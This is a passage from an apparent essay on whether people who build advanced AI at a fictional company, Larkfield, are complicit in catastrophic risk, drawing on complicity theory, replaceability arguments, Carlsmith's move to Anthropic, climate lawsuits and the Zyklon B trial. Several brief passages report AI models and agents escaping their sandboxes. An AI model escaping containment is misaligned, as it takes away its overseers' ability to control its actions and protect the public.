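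Step 4 then fails too, because killing requires a direct contribution. Gardner defines killing as causing a death other than by contributing to a killing by someone else. A parent who leaves a toddler locked in the house without food for a month kills her, but a parent who fails to stop someone else from poisoning her does not, though he may be complicit in the killing. Similarly, a person can bring about torture or enslavement through someone else, but the other person is then the torturer or enslaver.

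Bazargan-Forward objects that this is a fact about words. A man who pays someone to lie has not lied, but he has done something morally equivalent. Bazargan-Forward compares a man who asks a friend to kill an enemy, with a 60% chance that the friend will do it, to a man who builds a machine that has a 60% chance of killing the enemy. If the enemy dies, the man is responsible on the same basis in both cases. This comparison is a good reason to doubt that accomplices are always less guilty than principals. Gardner can accept that, because he does not rank them by guilt. He wants to keep track of who must answer for which act, and the friend must answer for the killing in a way that a machine cannot.

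Gardner also allows a group to be the principal, with its members as accomplices. Larkfield could then be the principal in its own reckless projects, and its staff could be complicit in them. It is less clear that the whole AI industry could be a principal. Lawford-Smith, in *Does Purchasing Make Consumers Complicit in Global Labour Injustice?*, argues that a group is responsible for what it does only if it has control, which usually requires some procedure for making decisions. The world's consumers have no such procedure. Larkfield has a board and a founder who can change its plans, but rival companies have no joint procedure for slowing down unless they create one.

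### What overdetermination proves

Kutz gave up the causal requirement because of cases like Dresden. Gardner thinks Kutz did so too quickly, and Björn Petersson explains why in detail. Blomberg mentions Petersson's work as one way a causal theory might handle the hitman's donors.

Petersson notices that people conflate three claims about the airmen: that each contributed very little, that nobody could perceive his contribution, and that he made no difference. A tiny contribution is still a contribution, and one eight-thousandth of an atrocity may itself be an atrocity. A contribution that nobody can detect also counts, though people should be slow to accuse someone when they cannot trace what he did. An airman could deny that he helped to cause the firestorm only if he made no difference at all.

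Even then, his denial does not follow from the fact that Dresden would have burned without him. Some philosophers do not think a cause has to be necessary for its effect, so for them this fact is irrelevant. Others do, but they can ask whether the city would have burned at exactly the same time and in exactly the same way without his bombs. It would not have, so he can still count as one of the causes of the fire. This test is very easy to pass. If a pilot's mother had not posted the letter he carried in his back pocket, the raid would also have differed in some minute detail. Petersson therefore claims only that every cause must pass the test, not that everything that passes is a cause.

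He also finds a gap in Kutz's theory. Trawler crews can empty a sea of fish even though each works only for itself and the stock would still have collapsed if any one crew had stayed in port. Because the crews have no shared goal, Kutz cannot hold them responsible as participants. If overdetermination also means that no crew caused the collapse, nobody is responsible. Lawson fills this gap by treating knowledge as enough for responsibility, and Petersson fills it by maintaining that each crew did help cause the collapse.

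The two sides still disagree about people who take part but contribute nothing. Lawson describes a man who joins a genocide and, despite his best efforts, fails to contribute to the killings. Lawson thinks he shares the blame for them because others carry out the plan he has joined. Petersson takes his example from a television comedy in which the mother of a blind young neo-Nazi secretly replaces his swastika badges with cute, harmless ones. Petersson imagines him marching in a violent demonstration, where the badges reduce the hostility. Petersson thinks he deserves blame for trying to take part, but hardly for violence he made less likely. Petersson's verdict seems better. Lawson's example is persuasive partly because it is hard to picture a man turning up eagerly at a massacre without encouraging anybody.

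Few people who build advanced AI are in that position, because companies seldom keep paying people for years if their work achieves nothing. The two views agree that most of these people are involved, but it is harder to say how much.

### How much each person shares

Chiara Lepora, a doctor who has worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin give the fullest answer in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). They distinguish people who commit a wrong together from accomplices, who contribute to a wrong that others commit or do something that might contribute to it. Their short summary of the book, *On complicity and compromise* (2017), calls everyone who cooperates in a wrong a "co-principal" who bears full responsibility for it. The driver of a getaway car, for example, is as much a part of the robbery as the gang members with guns.

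How much blame an accomplice deserves depends on how bad the wrong is, how responsible she is for contributing, how much she contributes, and how far she shares the wrongdoers' purposes. Several things affect the size of a contribution:

- **How essential it is.** Someone who smuggles a rifle past security to an assassin makes an essential contribution if the murder could not realistically have happened otherwise. A back-up assassin who never fires is potentially essential, since the first one might have missed.
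- **How close it is to the harm.** Firing the rifle is closer than buying it.
- **How reversible it is.** A company can withdraw access to a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall one that the public has already downloaded.

An accomplice is responsible only if she acted voluntarily and knew, or could and should have known, that she was contributing to an act and that the act was wrong. If any of these conditions fails completely, she deserves no blame. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint is complicit in the robbery but blameless. Ignorance does not excuse someone who could have found out and should have tried, so it does not excuse Larkfield's investor, who sits on the board and has never asked about the risk.

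Sharing the wrongdoers' purposes makes things worse, but Lepora and Goodin do not require it. Contributing knowingly is enough. An online guide, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, gives their formula as follows:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

As an invented example, suppose that two people are each fully responsible, which counts as 1, for helping with a wrong whose badness is 10. A reluctant expert contributes 0.3 and does not share the purpose, so her blame is 3. An enthusiastic intern contributes only 0.05, which gives 0.5, but he scores 4 for shared purpose, so his blame is 4.5, more than the expert's even though she contributed far more.

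An accomplice can also be more to blame than the principal. Lepora and Goodin discuss Sam, who makes Jim shoot a woman by threatening to kill Jim's wife. Jim does the worse thing because he pulls the trigger, but Sam deserves more blame because only Jim acts under duress. Lepora and Goodin therefore measure the badness of the killing rather than the guilt of the killer.

One objection to the formula is that it does not multiply shared purpose by badness, so wholehearted support for shoplifting could add as much blame as wholehearted support for a massacre. Lawson would also object to letting a large contribution make up for a minor role. In his view, the kind of role a person plays takes priority over the size of the contribution, so the clerk cannot become more blameworthy than the vice-president by packing more mines.

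Multiplying by badness causes another problem when the harm is as great as human extinction. Suppose Larkfield adds one percentage point to the risk, or 80 million expected deaths, and the cook does a millionth of the company's work. His share is then 80 expected deaths, but nobody would judge him as they would someone who had knowingly caused 80 deaths. Lepora and Goodin can avoid this result because they ask whether the wrong depends on a contribution in some realistic course of events, rather than what share of the work it represents. The staff could eat somewhere else, so no likely route to catastrophe depends on the canteen, and the cook's contribution is close to zero.

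### The six people at Larkfield

If we assume that Larkfield's work is reckless, the three accounts lead to these verdicts:

| Person | Participation | Causal contribution | Degree of blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | Answers for the whole project, whose goals he sets | Directs what the company does | Highest, as a co-principal |
| Researcher | Complicit, since she means to make the models more capable | Complicit, since her method sped up the work | High, and a co-principal if she has made the founder's plan her own |
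| Safety researcher | Complicit if his testing is part of getting models released | Helps to sell the models, but a good enough justification may clear him | Complicit even if he is right to stay, though less to blame |
| Investor | Complicit, since she paid for the project and sits on the board | Complicit, if her money helped | Substantial, since she should have asked about the risk |
| Chip engineer | Complicit only if knowledge is enough, since she has no part in Larkfield's plans | Helps from a distance, and the chips' other uses may justify it | Low |
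| Cook | At the outer edge at most | Hardly helps, if at all | None, or almost none |

The accounts agree about the founder, the researcher and the investor, but for different reasons. The researcher found the method and Larkfield used it, even though several other people could have found it within a year. Whether the fact that others could have found it gives her a defence is a separate question.

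Whether the safety researcher takes part in Larkfield's goal depends largely on how we describe his work. Kutz says that the mine firm's engineer takes part in its goal under some descriptions and not under others. The safety researcher's work can be described as making the next model less dangerous or as getting it ready for customers, and both descriptions can be true. If Larkfield uses his tests to help sell its models, he has a part in selling them, whatever he would like his role to be.

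Gardner believes that at least some questions of justification have to be answered before we can judge somebody an accomplice. If the safety researcher works at Larkfield to reduce the danger, and reduces it enough to outweigh the help he gives, he may not be complicit at all. But a justification has to be among a person's actual reasons, so a colleague who does the same tests for the salary cannot use it.

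Lepora and Goodin think that justified complicity is still complicity. Their example is an aid agency that cannot feed starving people without also supplying a warlord. Feeding them may be the lesser evil, but the agency should admit that it is helping the warlord. This seems the better way to think about the safety researcher. Even if he is right to stay, he should care how the company uses his name. If customers take his tests as proof that a model is safe when the tests show much less, he has a reason to correct them that an outsider lacks.

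The cook shows how easily both main theories can go too far. He knows what the founder has said, so if any knowing help is enough, he is complicit, and so is the driver of the bus that brings the staff to work. Lawson's question about roles gives a more sensible result. The shipping clerk's job is to get the mines to their destination, whereas the cook can do his job without knowing what Larkfield makes, and would do the same work at a hotel. If he had chosen Larkfield because he wanted it to win the AI race, then under the formula he would be much more to blame for the same work. That seems too harsh, and it is another reason to doubt that shared purpose should count separately from what a person contributes.

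### When nobody intends the catastrophe

The attackers, the donors and the mine sellers all take part in something whose purpose is to hurt people. Larkfield's staff want to build useful machines, and a catastrophe would kill them too. If they do wrong, they do so by being reckless, which means taking a serious risk with other people's lives without a good enough reason. The catastrophe may also never happen. Tracy Isaacs, a philosopher whom Lawson quotes, argues against Kutz that nobody can be responsible for taking part in a collective act "that does not take place". If so, nobody can be complicit in an extinction that has not occurred. But if exposing people to a grave risk wrongs them, as it does with the revolver that does not fire, the wrong takes place when the company takes the risk.

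Kutz's theory can cover this because Larkfield, unlike a crowd of motorists, has a plan, and its staff intend to carry out their parts of it. To share in the recklessness, each of them must intend to take part in the risky act itself. A demolition firm, for example, might decide to blow up a tower without clearing the street, because clearing it would take another day. A worker who sets the charges knowing that the street is open takes part in something reckless, even if she hopes nobody gets hurt. Her colleague, who has good reason to think the police have closed the street, takes part only in knocking down a tower. Larkfield's researcher is like the first worker if she knows about the risk and the founder's decision to accept it.

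Lawson requires a person to know that she is contributing to a harm, but nobody knows that AI will cause one. To apply to AI, his principle would have to cover knowingly contributing to a risk. In *Marginal participation, complicity, and agnotology*, Hormio (2017) takes a similar step for climate change. She argues that no individual is responsible for climate change as such, but that individuals can be responsible for raising the risk of serious harm to others. She also argues that some complicity calls only for regret, not blame. Someone like the chip engineer may therefore have done nothing blameworthy and still reasonably wish that Larkfield were not a customer.

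In an example from Bazargan-Forward, a disabled man asks a friend to clean his front yard, and the friend recklessly ruins the neighbours' prized orchids. The man has to pay for the damage, although he only wanted a tidy yard. If the friend had killed the neighbours' child, the man would bear little or no responsibility, because nobody could have foreseen it and the request was trivial. Larkfield's investor is in a worse position on both counts, because the founder has announced the danger in interviews and what she pays him to do could affect everyone alive. But having to pay for damage is different from sharing the guilt for it, and Bazargan-Forward leaves open whether authorising someone makes a person complicit in wrongs that she foresees but does not intend.

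Gardner holds that well-meant help is still help, though he leaves aside exactly what an accomplice must know or intend. But whether someone counts as a helper or a principal on his view depends on how we define the wrong. If the wrong is gambling with people's lives, Larkfield commits it by deciding to go ahead, and the researcher is an accomplice. If the wrong is simply doing something that makes deaths more likely, she commits it herself whenever her methods bring a dangerous model closer. Gardner accepts that a person who acts through others can be a principal in wrongs that consist only in having certain consequences. So critics who accuse every builder of "raising the risk" make a graver charge than complicity, and they need to show that each person they accuse did raise it.

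Lepora and Goodin's account covers recklessness most easily, because they do not require a shared purpose and they judge a contribution by what a person could and should have expected when she acted, whether or not the harm occurs. But they require that she could and should have known that the work was wrong. A researcher who has carefully studied the evidence and reasonably puts the risk at one in a billion may not meet that condition. Another researcher may accept the founder's estimate of one in ten and still conclude, after honest thought, that the possible cures are worth it. If the work is wrong, her mistake is moral rather than factual, and it excuses her only if nobody could have expected her to see that she has no right to make that choice for eight billion people.

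## The defences "someone else would do it" and "better me than them"

George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. His health is poor, his children are small, and his wife has to support the family, which strains all of them. An older colleague can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The colleague isn't keen on them either, but he points out that if George refuses, the job will go to another young chemist who has no scruples and will probably advance the research faster.

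In a thought experiment from the philosopher Bernard Williams's *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), a colleague offers George the two defences that builders of catastrophic technologies rely on most. The first, "someone else would do it", means that refusing would achieve nothing. People who use the second, "better me than them", make the stronger claim that refusing would make things worse. If they are right, they have a positive reason to take the job, not just an excuse.

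### Eight hundred deaths or forty

The harm a person adds by taking a job can depend heavily on who would otherwise have taken it, as some invented figures show. Suppose the work of Larkfield's capabilities researcher raises the chance of human extinction by one in ten million. With 8 billion people alive, that is 800 expected deaths. If she had turned the job down, Larkfield would have hired the next applicant, whose work would have raised the risk by 95% as much, for 760 expected deaths. By taking the job, she therefore adds only 40. If the next applicant were more reckless and would have raised the risk by 10% more than she does, the expected toll without her would be 880, and she would save 80 expected lives by taking the job.

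The answer depends on a number that nobody can look up, and anyone who wants the job has a motive to choose a convenient one. But there is some evidence. If Larkfield pays her far more than the next applicant asked for, it evidently doubts that he is nearly as good. Her new training method took months off the schedule. Others would probably have found it within the year, but Larkfield had it sooner because of her. And if her replacement leaves a rival AI company, that company must fill his post, and so on until somebody enters the field from outside or a post stays empty. Her refusal may therefore set the industry back by much more than the difference between her and the runner-up.

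The discount applies to good work too, so anyone who says that the dangerous work would have happened anyway should ask whether the protective work would have as well. Suppose Larkfield's safety researcher lowers the risk by one in five million through his tests, which saves an expected 1,600 lives, and raises it by one in ten million by helping to sell the models, which loses an expected 800. On balance he saves 800. But if the next applicant would have done 95% of both, he saves only 40 by taking the job.

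### Whether a replacement makes the wrong smaller

For a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, the researcher should answer for 40 expected deaths, not 800, because her refusal would have prevented only 40. By the same reasoning, George should take the job, since he needs the money and would slow the research down. Williams objects mainly to how obvious this makes the answer look. He thinks people are specially responsible for what they do themselves, and that George cannot treat his deepest convictions as one more item in a sum without becoming alienated from his own actions. The usual reply is that by refusing, George protects his integrity at the expense of the people who will be killed if the zealous chemist makes the weapons deadlier.

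In some cases the defence plainly fails. A hired killer cannot excuse himself by saying that a colleague would have accepted the contract. The victim had a right not to be killed by either of them, and the colleague's willingness to violate that right does not justify the killing.

"Someone else would do it" also fails to show that the researcher didn't help to cause the result, since people can help to cause something that would have happened without them, as the airmen did at Dresden. Katz (2023), in *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*, supports this with a test from legal theory. Under this test, something is a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of actual conditions that together were enough for the result. If four people vote for a measure that needs three votes, each vote counts as a cause, because it forms a set of three with any two of the others,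 and that set would be too small without it.

The researcher's position is simpler than a voter's, because she did the work while her would-be replacement took some other job and contributed nothing. However, Katz thinks that a contribution to wrongdoing can be too slight to make an act wrong all things considered, and that this is often true of buying from a chain with a million other customers.

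Replaceability therefore weakens the case for refusing but doesn't eliminate it. The researcher would prevent fewer deaths by leaving than she might have thought, though 40 deaths are still a lot to weigh against a salary. Her reason not to take part in wronging people is unchanged. That reason is strong for someone whose job is making the models more capable, but it hardly applies to the cook. A person in George's situation may also deserve less blame for the same wrong, because it is hard to demand that he impoverish his family for a refusal that changes little.

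### When everyone reasons this way

Suppose 1,000 researchers do work like hers, and each raises the risk by one in ten million. Together they raise it by one in ten thousand, which means 800,000 expected deaths. If each counts only the 40 that she could prevent by refusing, together they count 40,000 and leave out the other 760,000.

Each researcher may be right about what her own refusal would achieve while everyone else is willing to do the work. But if only 1,300 people in the world can do it and the companies have 1,000 posts, they can fill every post until 300 people have refused. After that, each further refusal leaves a post empty. Whether a researcher is replaceable therefore depends on how many others have already refused, so when she says that someone else would do it, she is partly predicting that her colleagues will reason as she does.

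People who could each be replaced can try to refuse together. In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the American military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk". According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. Hundreds of their employees responded with a letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided", which urged the companies to resist the same pressure. Campaigners who call for people to shun AI company employees have a similar aim, since stigma discourages all the possible replacements at once.

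Companies are in the same position as their staff. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the petition in which AI company employees asked the US government for help in slowing development, describes each company and country as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, added that he would like the companies to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily before the government gets involved. If they did, each company would have a weaker claim that stopping is pointless, and any that turned down a workable agreement could no longer blame its rivals for the race.

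### The same defence in court

Fossil fuel companies use a version of the replaceability defence, which lawyers call market substitution, against climate lawsuits. They argue that if one company sells less oil, another will sell more. *Corporate defences in climate litigation* (Walker-Crawford, Reyes and colleagues, 2026) studied ten cases from eight jurisdictions and found that judges disagree about this defence.

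In the leading case, a district court in The Hague ordered Shell in 2021 to cut its emissions to 45% below their 2019 level by 2030, including emissions from customers who burn its products. Customers typically account for 80% to 90% of a fossil fuel company's total emissions, according to Setzer and Merner (2026). The district court was not persuaded by the market substitution argument, which holds that other companies would supply the fuel if Shell did not. The appeal court was persuaded, and overturned the order in 2024. *The Substitution Effect* (2025) reports that the appeal judges agreed total emissions would not fall if Shell sold less fuel. They therefore held that the environmental groups suing Shell did not have a strong enough interest in demanding a cut in customers' emissions.

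The appeal judges affirmed that Shell has a duty of care to reduce its emissions, though they found too little scientific agreement to fix a percentage. So they used substitution to decide whether a particular order would do any good, not whether Shell had a duty. A moral philosopher might similarly say that the researcher's replaceability affects what she would achieve by resigning more than what she owes to the people at risk. The Dutch Supreme Court heard the case in May 2026, and its ruling is due in early 2027.

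A Swiss court was less receptive. Islanders from Pari in Indonesia are suing Holcim, a maker of building materials, over damage from climate change. Holcim argued that if they won, other cement companies would produce the emissions instead. In December 2025 the cantonal court in Zug rejected this argument and let the case go ahead, saying that every contribution is essential to counteracting climate change. It has not yet decided whether Holcim is liable, and Holcim has appealed.

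TotalEnergies made a related argument in a Paris court, that emissions from its products belong to customers it does not control. According to *From Causation to Contribution* (Rocha, 2026), the court ruled on 25 June 2026 that extracting and selling oil inevitably leads to somebody burning it, and that the company can use its investments to influence how much is burned. The judges held that this contribution and influence together were enough to require TotalEnergies to address those emissions in the risk plan that large companies must produce under French law. They did not order it to produce less oil. The ruling concerns what customers do with a product rather than what competitors would do in the seller's place, but it rejects the same inference, that a company need not answer for a harm because others are involved in it.

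Walker-Crawford and colleagues trace the disagreement to different moral assumptions. Claimants tend to speak of a duty not to cause foreseeable harm, whatever others do, while companies tend to ask whether one firm's restraint would lower the total. George and his colleague could have had the same argument. The companies' argument is stronger for oil than for AI, because a leading researcher can't be replaced as exactly as a barrel of oil. Even with oil, replacement is seldom complete, because when a large seller withdraws, the price rises and some buyers use less.

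### Better us than a worse company

People use the second defence, "better me than them", to justify whole companies as well as single careers. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Nolan (2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, who wrote that his former colleagues at Anthropic understand the risks well but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe no rival would act as responsibly. Samuel Marks, who still works at Anthropic, said developers keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

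The argument can be sound. Suppose, again with invented figures, that Larkfield has one rival, which would build superintelligence with a 12% risk of extinction if left alone. Larkfield would build it with an 8% risk and has an even chance of getting there first. Because the rival now has to hurry, its risk rises to 14%. The overall risk is then the average, 11%, so Larkfield's entry saves 80 million expected lives. But if the rival hurries so much that its risk rises to 18%, the average is 13%, and Larkfield's entry adds 80 million expected deaths. Entering leaves the overall risk unchanged if the hurried rival's risk is 16%. A founder who compares only his own 8% with the rival's 12% ignores his effect on the rival's risk.

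Several competing companies can each believe that they are the most careful, and at most one of them is right. The belief can also go out of date. For example, the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project after learning that Germany was not building an atomic bomb. A company also has to stay careful when doing so hurts its business. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that Anthropic has removed from its charter a pledge to halt development of its models if it fails to control their risks. The company may have had good reasons, but the pledge would have helped distinguish it from a less responsible rival.

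A favourable calculation also doesn't answer the objection from consent, because at 11% Larkfield is still risking the lives of people who never agreed to it. If the founder's excuse is that the race leaves him only bad options, he should be trying to end the race.

### Joe Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts most of what the critics say but still took a job at Anthropic. He published an essay explaining his reasons in November 2025, shortly before he started there, so he had a personal stake in the conclusion. He had previously worked on the risk of AI seizing power at Open Philanthropy, a foundation. He showed the essay to both organisations before publishing it, but the views in it were his own.

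In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith puts the chance that the technology companies like Anthropic are building destroys humanity's entire future at 10% or more. He thinks Anthropic has a serious chance of playing an important part in that, and that "everyone who chooses to work there should face this fact directly". He also thinks that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk, that nobody has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that the medical and economic benefits do not currently justify the danger. The only kind of justification he considers viable for trying to build superintelligence is that somebody else may build it anyway.

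He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because a leading developer is unusually well placed to study the most advanced models for dangerous behaviour, publish the evidence, set an example for the industry and support regulation. He judges that these benefits outweigh the company's part in speeding up the race, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, but adds that this thought experiment has to include whatever Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. He is also wary of hopes that depend on the company making crippling commercial sacrifices.

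He then says that his decision does not depend on any of this, because working at Anthropic could be right even if the company did net harm, provided that his own work did net good. His job was to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and the written specification of how it should behave. He thought his background suited him unusually well to that work, so he was not claiming to be interchangeable with other applicants.

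In a footnote, Carlsmith says that, to a first approximation, an employee strengthens whatever the institution is doing, so someone who works for an institution that does net harm should expect to do net harm too. A particular job can be an exception if its own effects are good enough, but people have to check each case and correct for their biases. A job that passes this test might still be impermissible, for instance because it breaks a moral rule about taking part in wrongdoing or conflicts with the policy that a person would want everyone in her position to follow. Carlsmith does not try to settle these questions, but he reports a "reasonably strong intuition" that some people he knows are right to work at AI companies. He infers that if the intuition is reliable, a company's net harm alone is not enough to show that nobody should work there.

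The inference is valid, but it depends entirely on the intuition, and intuitions about one's friends are poor evidence. A less personal case makes the conclusion easier to accept. A doctor who treats prisoners in an unjust prison may be right to work there even though the prison should close. Her position would be different if the governor used her presence to persuade judges to send more prisoners. Whether Carlsmith's job is more like the first case or the second depends on what Anthropic does with the help and credibility he gives it.

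Another footnote considers whether a careful company should stop in the hope that others will too. The AI race looks like a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by competing whatever the others do, but all would do better if they all held back. Some decision theorists think each side should then follow the policy it wants everyone to follow, at least if the others reason in much the same way. Carlsmith replies that some competitors intend to keep competing regardless, so Anthropic's restraint would have no bearing on what they do. He therefore does not think Anthropic should shut down unilaterally now. But he says a time may come when it should drop out, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

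One reader commented that the essay fully justifies not working at Anthropic, yet Carlsmith concludes the opposite. Another replied that Carlsmith weighs the objections differently. The first reader also made a more useful point, that Carlsmith might have done more good as a lobbyist or diplomat working for an international treaty. Carlsmith mentions that he might do more valuable work elsewhere but does not explain his thinking, so the essay can show only that taking the job might be permissible, not that it was better than the alternatives.

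### The case against safety work at AI companies

The critics' main claim is that safety staff at AI companies do more harm than they realise. Remmelt Ellen, in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, argues that methods for inspecting and aligning models also help companies turn them into products, and that research into dangerous abilities can inspire others to build them. For example, in 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed a way of training AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour, partly to make AI safer, and it later became standard in making commercial chatbots. But it also made those chatbots less likely to produce abuse or dangerous instructions, so the example does not show which effect was larger.

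Ellen also objects to what he calls safety-washing. A company that looks serious about safety can more easily recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and win customers. This objection is strongest when the staff are sincere, because sincere people are more convincing. Carlsmith accepts that his move may lead people to trust Anthropic too much, and he wrote partly to limit that by listing his disagreements. But few customers will read that list, and more may hear that someone well known for worrying about AI has joined the company.

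The remaining worry is that the job changes the person. Ellen says that managers can reassign safety staff to product work, and that long hours among equally well-paid colleagues make it hard to keep perspective. Carlsmith sees similar dangers in his own job at Anthropic: the company may be an echo chamber, his salary is large, and the value of his shares depends on commercial success. He planned to keep his finances comfortable enough that he could leave, and to stay in touch with people who disagree with Anthropic. He also negotiated freedom to write about AI without the company's approval, except about his own work there. These precautions are sensible, but someone whose judgement has gradually become distorted may not notice that the precautions have failed.

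One commenter on Ellen's post gave the replaceability defence. If safety-minded people stay away, the companies will hire less skilled and less worried people instead, and the safety-washing will continue a little less effectively. The commenter added that even jobs improving AI capabilities are probably worth taking for this reason. A worried engineer may also be harder to dismiss than someone who works only on safety. Ellen answered that this treats a collective decision as an individual one. If the organisations that advise idealistic graduates all stopped recommending such jobs, a whole community would withdraw its endorsement. He would rather less talented people took the jobs.

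80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice and lists jobs at AI companies, told Ellen that working at these companies can be the best step for some of its readers, even in roles outside safety. Its guidance also urges "an enormous amount of care" before joining an organisation that might be a huge force for harm. Neither side measured how much safety staff speed up development or how much danger they remove, so their dispute gives more reason to doubt general answers than to accept either side's.

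### Pace and Chan on the exceptions

In *Debate: Is it ethical to work at AI capabilities companies?*, Ben Pace and Lawrence Chan tried to say when an exception is justified. They assigned the sides at random, so their statements are not necessarily their own views. Pace defended taking such jobs, Chan opposed it, and they spent under two hours looking for the best arguments they could find. Both assumed that the companies risk causing human extinction or something comparable.

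Pace offered four reasons that could justify joining:

- The employee has a concrete account of how her work may avert the disaster. Even a 10% chance of success would be enough.
- She can limit the damage a corrupt institution does, or rise through it and then resign in a way that starts a reform.
- She is senior enough to tell the public how dangerous the work is, and does so loudly.
- Matters are so bad that it is worth having somebody opposed to the project in a position of power, even if she cannot yet see how to use it.

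Pace was reluctant about the last of these and would allow it only to a handful of influential people. He pointed out that if half of a dangerous project's staff secretly opposed it, the project would depend on its opponents' labour. He suggested that opponents should supply less than 5% of an organisation's resources.

Chan granted that such cases are possible but guessed that, of the thousands who had joined an AI company citing safety, fewer than ten fitted any of Pace's descriptions. He argued that money and status draw people in, so a claim to have joined on ethical grounds deserves suspicion. Once inside, people come to find some ideas, such as a pause in AI development, unthinkable, and those who plan to speak out later can always wait for a better moment. Chan would make an exception for research that needs a company's unreleased models or computing power, if the company allows real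 academic freedom and the researcher is unusually resistant to peer pressure and money, but he thought almost nobody meets all these conditions.

Pace and Chan's most practical disagreement was about tripwires, conditions that an employee sets in advance for leaving. Pace proposed that a new employee publish her red lines, appoint three outsiders to question her every quarter, and promise to resign if two of them tell her to. A company that refused to hire somebody on those terms would show that nobody could work there ethically. Chan doubted that people would agree to this or that companies would hire them if they did, but both thought it worth testing. The proposal addresses the worry about biased judgement better than Carlsmith's precautions do, because it gives the decision to people whose salaries do not depend on it.

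They also disagreed about what the staff would otherwise do. Chan believed that most had better options in independent research, evaluation or policy. Pace guessed that the companies employed about a hundred safety researchers and a hundred policy researchers, and thought no independent organisations could hire that many. He said most of them would realistically have to take ordinary technology jobs at half to all of their old salary. Even if Pace was right, someone whose work does net harm improves matters by quitting, whether or not she then does anything useful.

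### Whether insiders change what companies do

All of these justifications for working inside a company assume that insiders can influence it. Pace and Chan could give few examples, and both kept returning to Daniel Kokotajlo. He left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he stood to lose valuable shares. OpenAI released former staff from these agreements after the press reported on them, so Kokotajlo did change a company policy, but he did it by leaving and going public.

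The evidence from 2026 is harder to interpret. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that safety researchers resigned publicly from both OpenAI and Anthropic in February. Both companies were still racing when Coxon left in September. The staff petition came in July, and Nolan writes that OpenAI and Anthropic then took steps to pause training, partly in response to such concern. But other explanations are at least as good. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which the company was running it. By 28 August OpenAI had started training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

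The petition is also weak evidence that staff can overrule their employers, because their employers agreed with it. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Dario Amodei among the signatories and reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it. According to Axios, Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording. The petition may still have made it easier for executives to ask the government for limits they already wanted.

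Coxon's resignation had a clearer effect outside Anthropic than inside it. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with his concerns and promised a bill to pause AI development. Days later, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) links that shift to the resignations and viral warnings, but also to security incidents in which AI agents escaped their sandboxes. Coxon's warning carried weight because he had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI. That supports Pace's view that an insider can do good by quitting, though it hardly justifies someone who joins and never quits.

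The one report of staff winning from within is *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), which draws on internal messages from October or earlier. This victory counts against the claim that employees are powerless, though it does not show that they could stop the training of a model on which their company's future depends.

That same autumn, OpenAI fired three of its safety and alignment staff. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking to the press and say they worked with outside experts within the company's rules at the time. This is their side of a disputed story. They say the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns. They also ask OpenAI to keep the promise Altman made publicly on 12 September to give independent evaluators employee-like access, and they worry that the company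 may use their firing as a pretext for backing away from it. If they are right about their former colleagues' fear, it weakens the case for staying on to object, because an employee who keeps quiet to protect her position has, for the time being, given up the influence that was supposed to justify staying.

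## Suppliers and scientists judged in the past: Zyklon B, IG Farben and the atomic bomb

Bruno Tesch owned a pest-control firm whose customers included the SS, the Nazi organisation that ran the concentration camps. The SS used the firm's main gas, an insecticide called Zyklon B, to murder prisoners at Auschwitz. When a British military court tried Tesch in Hamburg in March 1946, his lawyer used the replaceability defence, arguing that the SS would certainly have achieved its aims by other means if Tesch had not co-operated. The court sentenced Tesch and his deputy to death, and the British hanged both men.

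### The owner, the deputy and the technician

Tesch stood trial with Karl Weinbacher, his deputy, and Joachim Drosihn, the firm's senior gassing technician. *The Zyklon B Case*, the United Nations War Crimes Commission's report of the trial, records the charge that between 1941 and 1945 the three supplied the gas that killed Allied prisoners in the camps, knowing what it was for. They never handled this gas, because the manufacturer sent it straight to the customers. But Tesch said in a sworn statement, now in The National Archives, that his firm had the sole right to supply Zyklon B east of the Elbe. That area included Auschwitz, which according to the prosecution was taking nearly two tons a month by early 1944.

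C. L. Stirling, the court's legal adviser, told its members they had to be sure that the SS had gassed Allied nationals with Zyklon B, that Tesch's firm had supplied it, and that the accused knew what it was for. Tesch's lawyer argued that selling a product with legitimate uses could not be a war crime, even if the seller knew something of its misuse. The convictions imply that the court disagreed. But Zyklon B was a standard means of killing lice, so a seller who didn't know about the gassing would have been innocent, and the trial was largely about what each man knew.

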